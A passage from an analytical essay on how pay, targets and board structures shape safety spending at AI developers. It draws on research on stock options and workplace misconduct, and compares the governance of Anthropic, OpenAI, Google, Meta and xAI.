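The argument is weaker when investors already know about the risk. Armour and colleagues predict that firms with a record of enforcement against them will invest openly in compliance, because they have little left to hide. *Board Compliance* (Armour, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) found that fewer than 5 per cent of US public companies had set up a board compliance committee. These committees are most common in banking, pharmaceuticals and health care, where the authorities are active. The theory predicts this pattern, but firms in those industries also gain more from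 compliance, so they might have set up committees anyway. AI developers that openly warn investors about catastrophic risks have less to hide than the high-risk firm in the example, but investing openly in compliance could still reveal that they are riskier than their rivals.

Insurance could make some of the later savings visible sooner. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, points out that insurers bring future costs forward when they raise premiums. A developer that installed the $100 million system might pay a lower premium from the first year. Investors could then see a saving in the accounts without understanding the system themselves, provided the insurer could judge it correctly.

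### Options and the size of a disaster

A share option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price. If the market price rises above the strike price, the holder can buy at the strike price and gain the difference. If the market price is lower, the holder can leave the option unused and lose no money.

Suppose the strike price is $100. The shares will be worth $110 if all goes well and $60 after an incident. A safety measure costs $1 per share and halves the chance of an incident.

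| | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Share price if all goes well | $110 | $109 |
| Share price after an incident | $60 | $59 |
| Chance of an incident | 10% | 5% |
| Expected share price | $105.00 | $106.50 |
| Expected payoff from one option | $9.00 | $8.55 |

The measure raises the expected share price by $1.50 but lowers the option's expected payoff by 45 cents. The owners would gain from the measure at any cost below $2.50 per share, but a manager who holds only options would refuse to pay more than about 53 cents. This conflict arises even if the manager doesn't sell early.

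The option holder is also indifferent to how bad an incident is. Suppose a measure limited the damage from an incident, so that the share price fell to $90 instead of $60, but didn't make incidents rarer. At a 10 per cent chance of an incident, the measure would be worth $3 per share to the owners but nothing to the manager, whose option is worthless at either price. Containment and emergency plans often work this way.

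The effect depends on how far the share price is above the strike price. If the strike price in the example were $50, the option would still pay out after an incident, and the manager would gain $1.50 from the measure, the same as a shareholder. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, compares two chief executives who each hold 1,000 options at a strike price of $100. One works for a company whose shares trade at $125 and loses $25,000 if the price falls by $25. The other's company trades at $100, so those options would pay nothing if exercised that day, and the same fall would not reduce that payout.

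Early employees of a successful AI developer may hold options with strike prices far below the current share price. Such options should work much like shares, but the magazine describes a study of false financial reporting by the accounting researchers Christopher Armstrong and Daniel Taylor, which found that the terms of the original grant mattered more than later movements in the share price. An auditor should therefore be careful about assuming that old options are harmless. According to Armour and colleagues, American companies have moved from options towards restricted shares since the early 2000s, which reduces this problem but not the problem with holding periods.

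### Work that nobody measures

Most people who influence a safety decision do not run the company, and their shares may matter less to them than a target or a promotion. In their 1991 work on the multitask problem, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only some of a person's tasks, rewarding those tasks can reduce effort on the others, because people have limited time and attention. The employer may then do better with a weak bonus, or none at all.

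Suppose a team lead has 40 engineer-weeks to divide between new features and testing, and cares about both. The lead values the first week on either task at $2,000, and each further week on the same task at $50 less. Without a bonus, the lead gives each task 20 weeks. If the company pays the lead $500 for each week's worth of features, testing falls to 15 weeks. If the bonus is $2,000, testing falls to zero. The lead values testing as much as before, but the bonus makes features worth more to them.

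Armour and colleagues observe that managers tend to set targets for sales, costs or finished tasks because these are easy to measure and obviously linked to profit. The bank Wells Fargo set its employees aggressive sales targets, and they opened accounts that customers had not authorised. The prospect of promotion or dismissal can have the same effect as a bonus, so an investigator who reads only the bonus plan may miss the incentive.

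Targets also pass pressure down a company, even when nobody orders a subordinate to cut corners. *Executive Compensation and Misconduct* (Minor 2016) describes how the chief executive of the oil company BP made yearly "contracts" with about 250 senior managers, based on their divisions' annual profits. Poorly maintained pipes then caused an oil spill at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska. Prosecutors estimated that lax safety standards had saved BP about $9.6 million. The spill cost it at least $605 million, most of it for construction. If none of that construction would have been needed without the spill, saving the money made sense for BP's owners only if the chance of the spill was below 1.6 per cent.

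The manager who divides computing power among an AI developer's teams might have a target for finishing a training run. Every chip given to the safety team makes that target harder to meet, and less thorough testing doesn't hurt the manager's record until something goes wrong.

Managers also think about their next job. Future employers can see that someone launched a successful model on time, but they can't see an incident that a good test prevented. A head of product with no shares and no bonus can therefore still gain by releasing on schedule. But a manager whom everyone blames for a disaster may never get another senior post. Which effect is stronger depends on how likely outsiders are to trace the disaster to that manager. Tracing it is difficult in large projects with many managers.

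The prestige of being first creates a sharper conflict because only one company can have it. With a three-week delay, the firm may lose a small part of the model's sales, while its research chief may lose all the credit. A research chief who owns one per cent of the developer and never sells would lose about $520,000 by skipping the system in the example, but being first may be worth more than that to them. This motive won't appear in any pay report, though a director may get some idea of its strength from how executives react to a rival's launch.

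### What researchers found in ordinary firms

Executives in other industries have admitted to giving up firm value for short-term results. Graham et al. (2005), in *The economic implications*, asked executives how they decide what earnings to report, and 78 per cent admitted to sacrificing long-term value to make earnings look smoother. Duke Fuqua's *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value* reports that the study surveyed 401 senior financial executives in late 2003 and interviewed another 20. Of the firms surveyed, 55 per cent would delay starting a project rather than miss an earnings target. About 80 per cent would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance if the cuts did no harm in the short run but could do harm later, according to *Survey Finds Profit Pressure Is Leading to Poor Decisions*.

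The survey is valuable because the executives themselves said they were giving up long-term value, which an outsider can rarely establish, but it does not show how much. Of the spending they were willing to cut, maintenance is the closest to AI safety work, since outsiders don't notice at first when a firm cuts either. However, the executives were finance specialists talking about earnings, and some AI developers have founders who can ignore an analyst's forecast. Those founders may feel more pressure from a promised release date than from a quarterly earnings figure.

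*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compares injury rates at firms that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with rates at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Firms that barely meet or beat a forecast are more likely to have strained to do so. The study combines injury records from US workplaces between 2002 and 2011 with the earnings of 868 firms, excluding financial and regulated companies. About one worker in 24 was injured at firms that met or just beat forecasts, against one in 27 at the other firms, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. After the researchers controlled for other differences, injury rates were still 5 to 15 per cent higher in periods when a firm met or just beat its forecast.

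The injuries coincided with heavier workloads and with cuts in the kind of spending that includes training and supervision. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that the link was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries raised a firm's insurance costs more, and where the firm depended on government contracts it could lose over a poor safety record. Managers seem to have protected workers better when injuries were more expensive for the firm.

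The 12 per cent difference in injuries is a poor guide to the size of any effect at an AI developer, because workplace injuries are common and serious AI incidents are rare. The way managers saved money is more likely to apply there. An AI developer that is late with a release can also make its staff work faster and cut work that customers will not miss, but it usually has no equivalent of the union or the insurance bill.

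Outside attention sometimes goes with better safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) reports fewer injuries at firms that more analysts follow, especially firms with weak internal governance. Managers of such firms were also more likely to discuss safety when presenting results. Analysts may put pressure on managers with their forecasts while also watching how they respond. If AI developers list their shares, the effect on safety may depend partly on whether analysts ask about it.

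*CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* (Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz, 2024) looked at options, using data on 1,916 US firms between 2000 and 2018. It measured vega, which is how much a chief executive's wealth rises when the share price becomes more volatile. Options give a manager a high vega because wide swings in the share price increase the possible gains but not the possible losses. When vega was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between observations), violations of safety and labour law were 6.7 per cent more frequent and penalties were 5.5 per cent larger. The average firm had 0.4 violations a year, so the increase amounts to roughly three more violations a year per hundred firms.

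Higher vega might not have caused the violations, since firms that take risks with their workers may also prefer to pay in options. Chircop and colleagues therefore used a 2005 change in accounting rules that made companies record options as an expense. Companies then granted fewer options, and violations fell at the firms that had relied on them most, compared with those that had relied on them least.

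The study found no detectable effect from how strongly a chief executive's wealth depended on the share price itself. This suggests that the structure of the pay mattered more than the amount of equity. The study did not test holding periods, so this result does not count against the argument about them.

Minor studied environmental law-breaking at 1,459 large US companies between 1996 and 2006. He measured what proportion of a chief executive's yearly equity pay came as options rather than shares. Moving from all shares to all options raised the odds that the company would break environmental law the following year by 42 to 65 per cent. In one version of the analysis, the yearly chance rose from 15 to 20 per cent. The odds of a violation that ranked in the top quarter by size of fine almost tripled. For these serious violations, the effect also appeared when he followed the same chief executive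 at the same firm over time, so reckless firms hiring reckless people doesn't fully explain it.

Unlike Chircop and colleagues, Minor found no significant effect of vega. He argues that vega captures the risks investors can observe, and investors cannot tell when a company has stopped inspecting its pipes. His measure may therefore suit AI developers better, because investors cannot observe containment or security either. Both studies support the prediction that options make managers less careful, though they differ on how to measure the incentive. Armour and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Wowak, Mannor and Wowak that linked option pay to product safety problems, which are closer to an AI developer's business than factory injuries are.

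The owners may not have lost money, since Chircop and colleagues found that firms with more violations were more profitable. Some violations may have made money for the owners while harming workers, in which case the managers were serving the firm and the harm was an externality. Researchers can count workplace and environmental violations from official records, but a director at an AI developer would have to look for the abandoned test itself.

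### Managers who spend too much on safety

Managers sometimes have reasons to be more careful than the owners would like. An owner can invest in hundreds of companies, but a manager has one job and often keeps much of their wealth in one company's shares, so an incident that loses the owner very little money can leave the manager without a job and much poorer.

In the example, a chief executive with one per cent of the shares gained $306,000 by refusing the $100 million system and selling after two years. If an incident would also cost the chief executive $9 million personally, through dismissal and lost future pay, installing the system would leave them slightly better off. Fear of such a personal loss can also lead to overspending. Suppose the system cost $200 million and lowered firm value by $48 million. A chief executive who stayed for all five years would still install it if an incident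 would cost them personally more than about $6.4 million.

*Playing it safe?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2016) found evidence of such caution after American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. With less to fear from a takeover, managers could follow their own preferences more freely, and they made their firms less risky even though this reduced firm value. An earlier draft (Gormley and Matsa, 2014) reported that firms held more cash and that acquisitions in unrelated businesses rose by more than a quarter, compared with unaffected firms in the same state and industry. Share prices fell when the firms announced these acquisitions. The acquisitions were concentrated at firms whose managers had the most to lose, which were those with a greater risk of financial distress, more shares owned by insiders and younger chief executives.

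Stock options might correct a manager's excessive caution. Kellogg Insight's *How Risk Aversion Motivates Executives* describes research on firms that had learned their workers were exposed to a carcinogen. Managers at these firms became averse to risk, and stock options reduced this aversion. A director who removes options to protect safety may therefore make managers too timid in other parts of the business.

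The founders of some AI developers are at least as hard to remove as the managers in Gormley and Matsa's study, and many of them have most of their wealth in one company. They might therefore overspend on safety, but caution about the company's survival leads to more safety work only where the manager fears an incident more than falling behind. Managers who want to protect the firm will choose whatever they think makes failure less likely. At a developer that could lose its customers to a rival within months, this may mean releasing on time.

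Managers may also spend more on safety than firm value justifies because they are convinced AI is dangerous. This is an agency cost to shareholders, unless the company's owners or its mission allowed the chief executive to put the public first. So a director cannot assume that a manager who fails to maximise firm value is spending too little on safety.

### Managers who judge the risk differently

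*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a large body of sociological research in which managers resist spending on safety when it conflicts with profit. It adds that this resistance alone does not show that managers are inefficient. The spending may not be worth it to the firm, even where the industry as a whole would gain from more of it, as in the market Tsoy studied.

A manager may also have a different estimate of the danger. A manager who expects the $100 million system to cut the yearly chance of an incident by only one percentage point is right, on that estimate, to refuse it, however long they plan to hold their shares.

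*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes two situations that can look alike from outside. A "rushed reasonable developer" has the same beliefs and values as the people who want more safety, but outside pressure forces it to continue. For instance, it may have a competitor a year behind and think that letting the competitor catch up would be disastrous. Under "limited political will", the developer cares much less about the danger, and people who do care have only some power over it, for example as employees who might threaten to resign.

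The rushed developer will skip some safety measures that would be worth taking in a calmer market. It spends the time and money it has on the measures that reduce risk most for the resources they use. If its lead over the competitor grows, it should spend more on safety. If new evidence shows that one danger is greater than another, it should shift effort toward the greater one. A manager at such a company may drop the three-week test without gaining personally, because a different measure would do more good in the same time.

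Under limited political will, the developer's actions depend on who is applying the pressure. Well-informed employees can ask for the measures they think most effective and check that the company carries them out. Regulators or poorly informed critics may instead accept whatever is easy to explain, and the company will choose inexpensive measures that satisfy them. Redwood Research worries that much of this effort could turn into "safety theater". This can happen even when managers and owners have the same interests, since a display that reassures regulators may raise the firm's value.

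Redwood Research treats the developer as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out the possibility that a manager describes the company as rushed because the manager gains from an early release. The manager may even believe the company is rushed. People with a large bonus at stake tend to find the arguments for earning it convincing, and a company in a race may promote those who think the danger is small. So even when everyone is completely honest, it can be hard to separate what managers believe from what benefits them.

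The two reasons for refusing lead to different decisions when the evidence changes. If new tests showed convincingly that the $100 million system would cut the yearly chance of an incident from 3 per cent to 1, a manager who had refused because they expected a smaller reduction would now accept. The chief executive who plans to sell after two years would still refuse, and would accept only if the reduction reached about 2.9 percentage points, almost the entire risk.

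## Checking who can overrule the managers of an AI developer

If a chief executive refuses the $100 million system because they plan to sell early, better evidence is unlikely to change their mind, so someone with power over them has to make the decision.

At an ordinary listed company, shareholders can overrule the managers through the board. They elect the directors, usually every year, and the directors can hire and dismiss the chief executive. Managers also face pressure from outsiders. If bad management pushes the share price down, another company can buy most of the shares cheaply, elect its own directors and replace the managers. An activist investor with only a small stake can also get its candidates elected as directors by persuading other shareholders to vote for them.

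The threat of a takeover or an activist campaign doesn't help much with a decision like this one. Refusing the system costs the owners $52 million. At a developer worth $100 billion, that is about five cents on a $100 share, and nobody would launch a takeover to get it back. An activist who read the accounts would see the cost of the system but not the savings, and might press the managers to cancel it. Shareholders are better at punishing losses once they are large and visible, which for safety is usually after an incident.

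Outside shareholders have even less power than this at most of the leading AI developers. To find out who can overrule the managers, a director or investor can ask who appoints the directors, who votes the shares, what purpose the directors must serve, and who can sue them.

### The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. Its board has seven seats. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the directors, while the founders' votes decide the other three.

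Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a single Class T share, which carries the power to choose directors but no claim on profits. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that four trustees were in office in late October and a fifth seat was empty. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. To thezvi, the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and the trustees' backgrounds support that view.

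Trustees who own no shares and earn no bonus gain nothing from a skipped test and bear none of the owners' loss, so they have no financial reason to rush a model out or to stop anyone else from doing so. Whether they act depends on their judgement, their concern for their reputation and how much they know. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped to choose the first trustees, and the trustees now elect their own successors.

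The trust also works slowly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. It has to act through the directors it elects. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), adds that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Suppose the trustees hear, ten days before a release, that the chief executive has turned down the three-week test. They could urge their four directors to step in. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them, but the model would probably be out before they had found and briefed new ones.

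An empty seat on the board weakens the trust further. The blog post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October 2026, before the public filing. One of the trust's four directors had resigned in May, and the trust had not yet replaced him. That left three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so for more than four months Dario Amodei could have decided the outcome if the board had split evenly over a safety measure.

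Although the trustees have no financial interest in the company, the directors they appoint may have one. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is one of the directors the trust appointed and holds 9,410 restricted stock units, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A charitable fund he set up also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the company's IPO. Hastings could not take that money back, but he might still care how well the fund's investment does.

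### The founders' votes, and the way round the trust

Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote, which the founders control through a special share. Anthropic has five classes of shares, and most of them separate voting rights from financial rights.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
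| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the co-founders own | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

Founder LLC has seven members, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. Selling more shares to the public does not reduce the LLC's 50.1 per cent vote. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four founders can control that vote, because a majority of the members directs it.

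The founders' share of the votes is far larger than their share of the company. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares make up about 5 per cent of Anthropic, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in all. Financial Express puts the seven founders' combined holding after the listing at about 1.7 billion shares, or a tenth of the company. Any four of them hold about 6 per cent. If four founders used their votes to keep out directors who would have installed the $100 million system, they would bear only about $3 million of the owners' $52 million loss, and less after giving away the shares they have pledged to charity.

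The founders are also managers whom the board is supposed to check. Tom Brown is chief compute officer and Jared Kaplan is chief science officer. Both are likely to influence which team gets the chips and what the company trains next, and as founders they help choose three of the directors who oversee them.

The founders' control has some limits. If no majority of them agrees, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, which gives outside investors much more influence. With seven founders voting yes or no, this would happen only if someone abstained, but an even split becomes possible once one founder has left. The share expires when Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the founders as members for 90 days. Until then, two of three remaining founders could direct a majority of general votes.

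Beyond their three seats, the founders can also overrule the trust with the employees' support, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus. Employees vote on such matters with their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. In the earlier charter, loops found no way for other shareholders to override the trust, but the trust's own agreement, which was not public at the time, may have contained one.

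This arrangement could protect the company from trustees who abuse their position or make a serious mistake, but it also lets managers ask their own subordinates to overrule the body that checks them. This may be less worrying because employees will not personally keep the money from the shares they have pledged to charity. But many probably own other shares, and their gifts to charity are worth more when the share price is high.

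Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the trust can elect a majority of its board. Such companies do not need an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The trust elects four directors itself, so her place there probably matters most for the other three seats, which the founders' votes already decide.

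The founders' control is new. Before the listing, investors with preferred shares elected one of the seven directors, but the founders' votes now decide that seat too. In September 2026 Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

It is also temporary, at least on paper. The employees' Class E shares expire with the founders' share, but the trust's share doesn't expire, so the trust should hold the most power in the company once enough founders have left. The board will then divide into three similar-sized groups with staggered three-year terms. With seven directors, no more than three would normally face election in one year, so an outsider who somehow gained the votes to choose directors would need two annual elections to win a majority.

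### What a public benefit purpose requires of directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose stated in its charter. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Willison (2026) found that the original 2021 charter referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement".

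Both versions are broad enough that either side could cite them in an argument about the three-week test. The safety team could point to the word "responsibly", and the head of product could reply that humanity benefits when a careful developer stays ahead of careless ones.

Delaware law, which governs the company, makes the balance hard to enforce. Directors fulfil the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and some people of sound judgement would approve it. Only shareholders can sue over it, and at a listed company they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard says was expected, $2 million is just over a millionth of Anthropic, so many investors could sue. People harmed by a model cannot sue over the balance, but they can still seek damages for their own injuries.

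A public benefit purpose allows managers to put the public first but seldom forces them to. Holding back a model for the public's sake is an agency cost to the shareholders of an ordinary company, but it can be a legitimate part of a manager's job at a public benefit corporation. This legal form can therefore narrow the gap between the firm's interests and society's if the managers want it to.

A public benefit duty makes it harder for the board to tell whether a manager is acting in the firm's interest. Suppose the research chief wants to release first for the prestige, and the firm loses money as a result. At an ordinary company, the board can ask whether the decision raised firm value. Under a public benefit duty, the research chief can also claim to have weighed the needs of patients who would benefit from faster medical research, and the directors have no common measure for testing that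 claim. Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict even with their long-term financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the public benefit duty.

### OpenAI's board against its staff and investors

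At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the board's formal power has already conflicted with other people's interests. In 2023 a non-profit controlled the company, and its directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four days later he was returning to his job, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

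Formally, nobody could overrule these directors. But more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, which had offered to hire them. If they had left, the directors would have controlled a company that could no longer do much. Many of the employees owned equity, and Altman's dismissal put in doubt a sale of staff shares that the company had been arranging at a valuation of about $86 billion.

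It is hard to tell how many people signed for the money, since some were loyal to Altman and the board had explained little about its reasons for dismissing him. Although the directors had the power to dismiss him, they could not make the 700 others stay, whatever their motives for signing.

An independent review later found that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and was not prompted by concerns about AI safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how staff would react if a board stopped a dangerous release. They might well have supported directors who showed them an alarming test result. It does show that people who can take their skills or money elsewhere may have more power than a charter gives them. Anthropic has written some of this power into its rules for overruling its trust. A dispute there might end in a vote of founders and employees, though they could still threaten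 to resign.

### The foundation that now controls OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a 26 per cent stake. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, it keeps the power to appoint and remove every director. This gives it more formal power over the board than Anthropic's trust has, because the trust chooses four of seven directors.

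The attorneys general of California and Delaware could influence the terms because they supervise charities. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general announced, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. A committee of the foundation can also require the company to halt a release.

OpenAI's rule about safety decisions goes further than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation. If the safety system cost $500 million, installing it would leave the owners $348 million worse off and society $410 million better off. Anthropic's directors could defend either installing or rejecting it as a fair balance. OpenAI's directors should install it if they treat the decision as a safety question and believe the estimates. A chief executive who wanted to avoid the cost could still argue that the delay was a commercial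 matter.

Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation has a financial reason to hesitate. With a 26 per cent stake, it would bear about $90 million of the $348 million loss and have that much less to spend on charitable work. If it takes the whole public's interest into account, it should still approve the system.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so when they review a decision by the company, they may be reviewing their own. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it was hard for such directors "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two members of the foundation's board are more independent. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. They can object to the company's decisions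 without having voted for them, but the foundation cannot replace anyone unless other directors agree.

### Companies where a founder or a parent decides

Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, are more like ordinary listed companies. Their shareholders elect the directors, but a few people hold most of the votes. At Google's parent company, Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have together held slightly more than half of the votes in recent years. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg alone holds about 60 per cent. SpaceX's 2026 stock market listing concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times.

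Zuckerberg and Musk also run their companies, so each has great influence over who sits on the board that could dismiss him. Anthropic's seven founders are in a weaker position because at least four of them have to agree while all seven remain, and even together they cannot elect a majority of the board.

A parent company can also overrule a developer's managers. Alphabet's chief executive can order the head of Google's AI laboratory to run the three-week test, even if the laboratory's own managers object. The parent may also have more to lose from an incident than a developer that sells only AI, because customers and regulators could punish its other businesses too. However, the parent may itself press the laboratory to skip the test if it wants the new model to keep those other businesses ahead of their rivals.

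None of these three companies has a public benefit purpose that binds its directors. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up its public benefit status the previous year. Anthropic's structure is harder to undo, because under the charter that loops examined, converting the trust's share into ordinary shares required the consent of the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders.

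### Whether protection from investors makes managers more careful

Anthropic wanted the founders' extra votes partly to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Founders who can't be voted out can ignore investors who expect to sell before a safety measure pays for itself. Anthropic's founders each sold only about 1.4 per cent of their shares in the offering, so they will share in any later losses for as long as they keep the rest.

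Gormley and Matsa's findings on takeover laws suggest that protected managers are more cautious, at some cost to the owners. But investors in technology companies do not seem to have suffered from unequal voting rights. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Over their first three years, companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

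These returns do not show that unequal votes made the companies perform better, because investors are more likely to accept unequal votes from founders whose companies already look promising. Many founders now have enough bargaining power to ask for them. Ritter found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Three years is also too short to reveal a mistake like DuPont's, and share returns do not measure harm to anyone but shareholders.

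Meta is the clearest example against protecting managers, because some of its investors asked for more care than its managers wanted to take. For years before its settlement with the states, shareholder activists tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and the company resisted them. With about 60 per cent of the votes, Zuckerberg could defeat any proposal even if every other shareholder supported it. The proposals might still have failed if every share had carried one vote, since many shareholders may have cared more about advertising revenue.

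Protecting managers from investors therefore helps only if the managers judge the danger better than investors do or care about it more. If they underestimate it, or want the prestige of being first, outsiders cannot vote to correct them. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports Anthropic's warning that the founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders, and that the voting structure could make it harder for shareholders to remove directors.

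Sharing the vote among seven people reduces the risk that one person's error goes uncorrected, but only to the extent that they are willing to outvote each other. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together in 2020, and some have known each other for more than a decade. They may trust one another enough to disagree openly, or share blind spots.

### Whether profit wears these structures down

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, argues that profit erodes structures like these over time. Frazier (2026) discussed Anthropic's filing with him in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, nine days before the listing.

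This kind of erosion can happen without anyone breaking the rules. A developer needs money for computing power and has to compete for researchers. Investors and researchers both expect a return, and they can ask for terms that favour profit whenever the developer raises money or hires. Directors who refuse may lose the money and staff to a rival. The company can gradually come to behave like any other even though its charter still states its purpose.

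The events at OpenAI in 2023 support Tallarita's argument, since staff and investors who stood to lose money defeated a board with no financial stake. xAI's decision to give up its public benefit status is a simpler example. Anthropic's changes in 2026 are harder to classify because they took a board seat away from investors, which should reduce the pressure for profit, but also gave more power to managers whose wealth depends on the share price.

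Anthropic's defenders could reply that it no longer needs investors' money badly enough to accept their terms. According to thezvi, it had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year.

However, thezvi also estimates that Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so at that rate the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue, though fewer if revenue keeps growing quickly. Anthropic must pay for much of this computing power even if it does not use it. It therefore needs each new model to sell, whoever elects its directors, and the head of product can cite that need to argue for an early release without mentioning the shareholders.

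OpenAI's restructuring is a better reason to doubt that erosion is inevitable. Earlier proposals would have left the non-profit mainly giving out grants, with little control over the business. Under the final terms, the non-profit kept its power over the board, which Aprill considers stronger protection. The attorneys general had the legal authority to object, and they did not depend on OpenAI for money or jobs. Erosion may therefore be slower where someone outside the company must approve changes to its structure.

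Aprill also warned that outsiders can hardly tell how well such a company governs itself, because it does not have to publish much. A charter shows who could overrule the managers, but not whether anyone would. An investor or auditor could learn more by asking for a case in which the trust or foundation refused the managers something they wanted, and asking what the managers did next.

| Developer | Who appoints the directors | Who votes the shares | What purpose binds the board | Who can sue |
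|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust appoints four of seven, and the founders' votes decide three | The founders have 50.1% of general votes through Founder LLC | A balance between shareholders, people affected and the long-term benefit of humanity | Shareholders with at least $2 million of shares, over the balance |
| OpenAI | The foundation appoints all of them | The foundation holds 26% of the equity, and investors and staff hold most of the rest | A similar balance, but only the mission counts in safety decisions | Shareholders with a large enough stake, over the balance, and the attorneys general, over the foundation |
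| Google (Alphabet) | Shareholders | Page and Brin have about half of the votes | Only the ordinary duties to the company and its shareholders | Shareholders, on the company's behalf |
| Meta | Shareholders | Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes | Only the ordinary duties | Shareholders, on the company's behalf |
| xAI (SpaceX) | SpaceX's shareholders | Musk has the dominant vote | Only the ordinary duties | SpaceX's shareholders, on the company's behalf |

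## Telling skimping from a sound decision in the record

A chief executive who plans to sell after two years and an honest one who doubts the estimates may both refuse the $100 million system. An investigator a year later will find the same refusal in both cases. Four questions help to tell the two cases apart, and documents written before the decision are usually a better source of answers than interviews afterwards.

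| Question | Documents that help to answer it | Answer that points to skimping |
|---|---|---|
| On what people knew at the time, would the measure have paid for the firm? | Estimates of cost, risk and delay from before the decision | Yes |
| Did the person who decided gain by refusing? | Bonus terms, plans to sell shares, promotion reviews, release targets | Yes |
| Did anyone report the risk to that person? | Test results, emails, minutes, requests for staff or chips | Yes |
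| Would a manager at a rival, with different incentives, have chosen the same? | Rivals' published tests and policies, accounts from people who have worked at both firms | No |

In the invented example, all four answers point to skimping if the safety team sent its estimates to the chief executive. The system was worth $52 million to the owners, the chief executive gained about $306,000 by refusing it, and a manager who held the same shares for five years would have accepted it. One different answer can change the finding. If the estimates never reached the chief executive, someone lower down may have skimped, or the company may lack a working way to pass on bad news. If the system would have cost the firm more than it saved, refusing it served the owners, however much harm the refusal exposed the public to.

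Whether an incident followed is weak evidence of whether a manager skimped or made a sound decision. A developer without the system would have no incident in 97 years out of 100, and about a third of the incidents it did have would have happened even with the system.

Comparing a manager's decision with those of rivals can mislead, because rival managers often have similar bonuses and are in the same race. If every developer skips a test, the managers may all be making a sound decision or all responding to the same bad incentive. It is more useful to compare the decision with that of someone who has different incentives, such as the head of a laboratory inside a large parent company.

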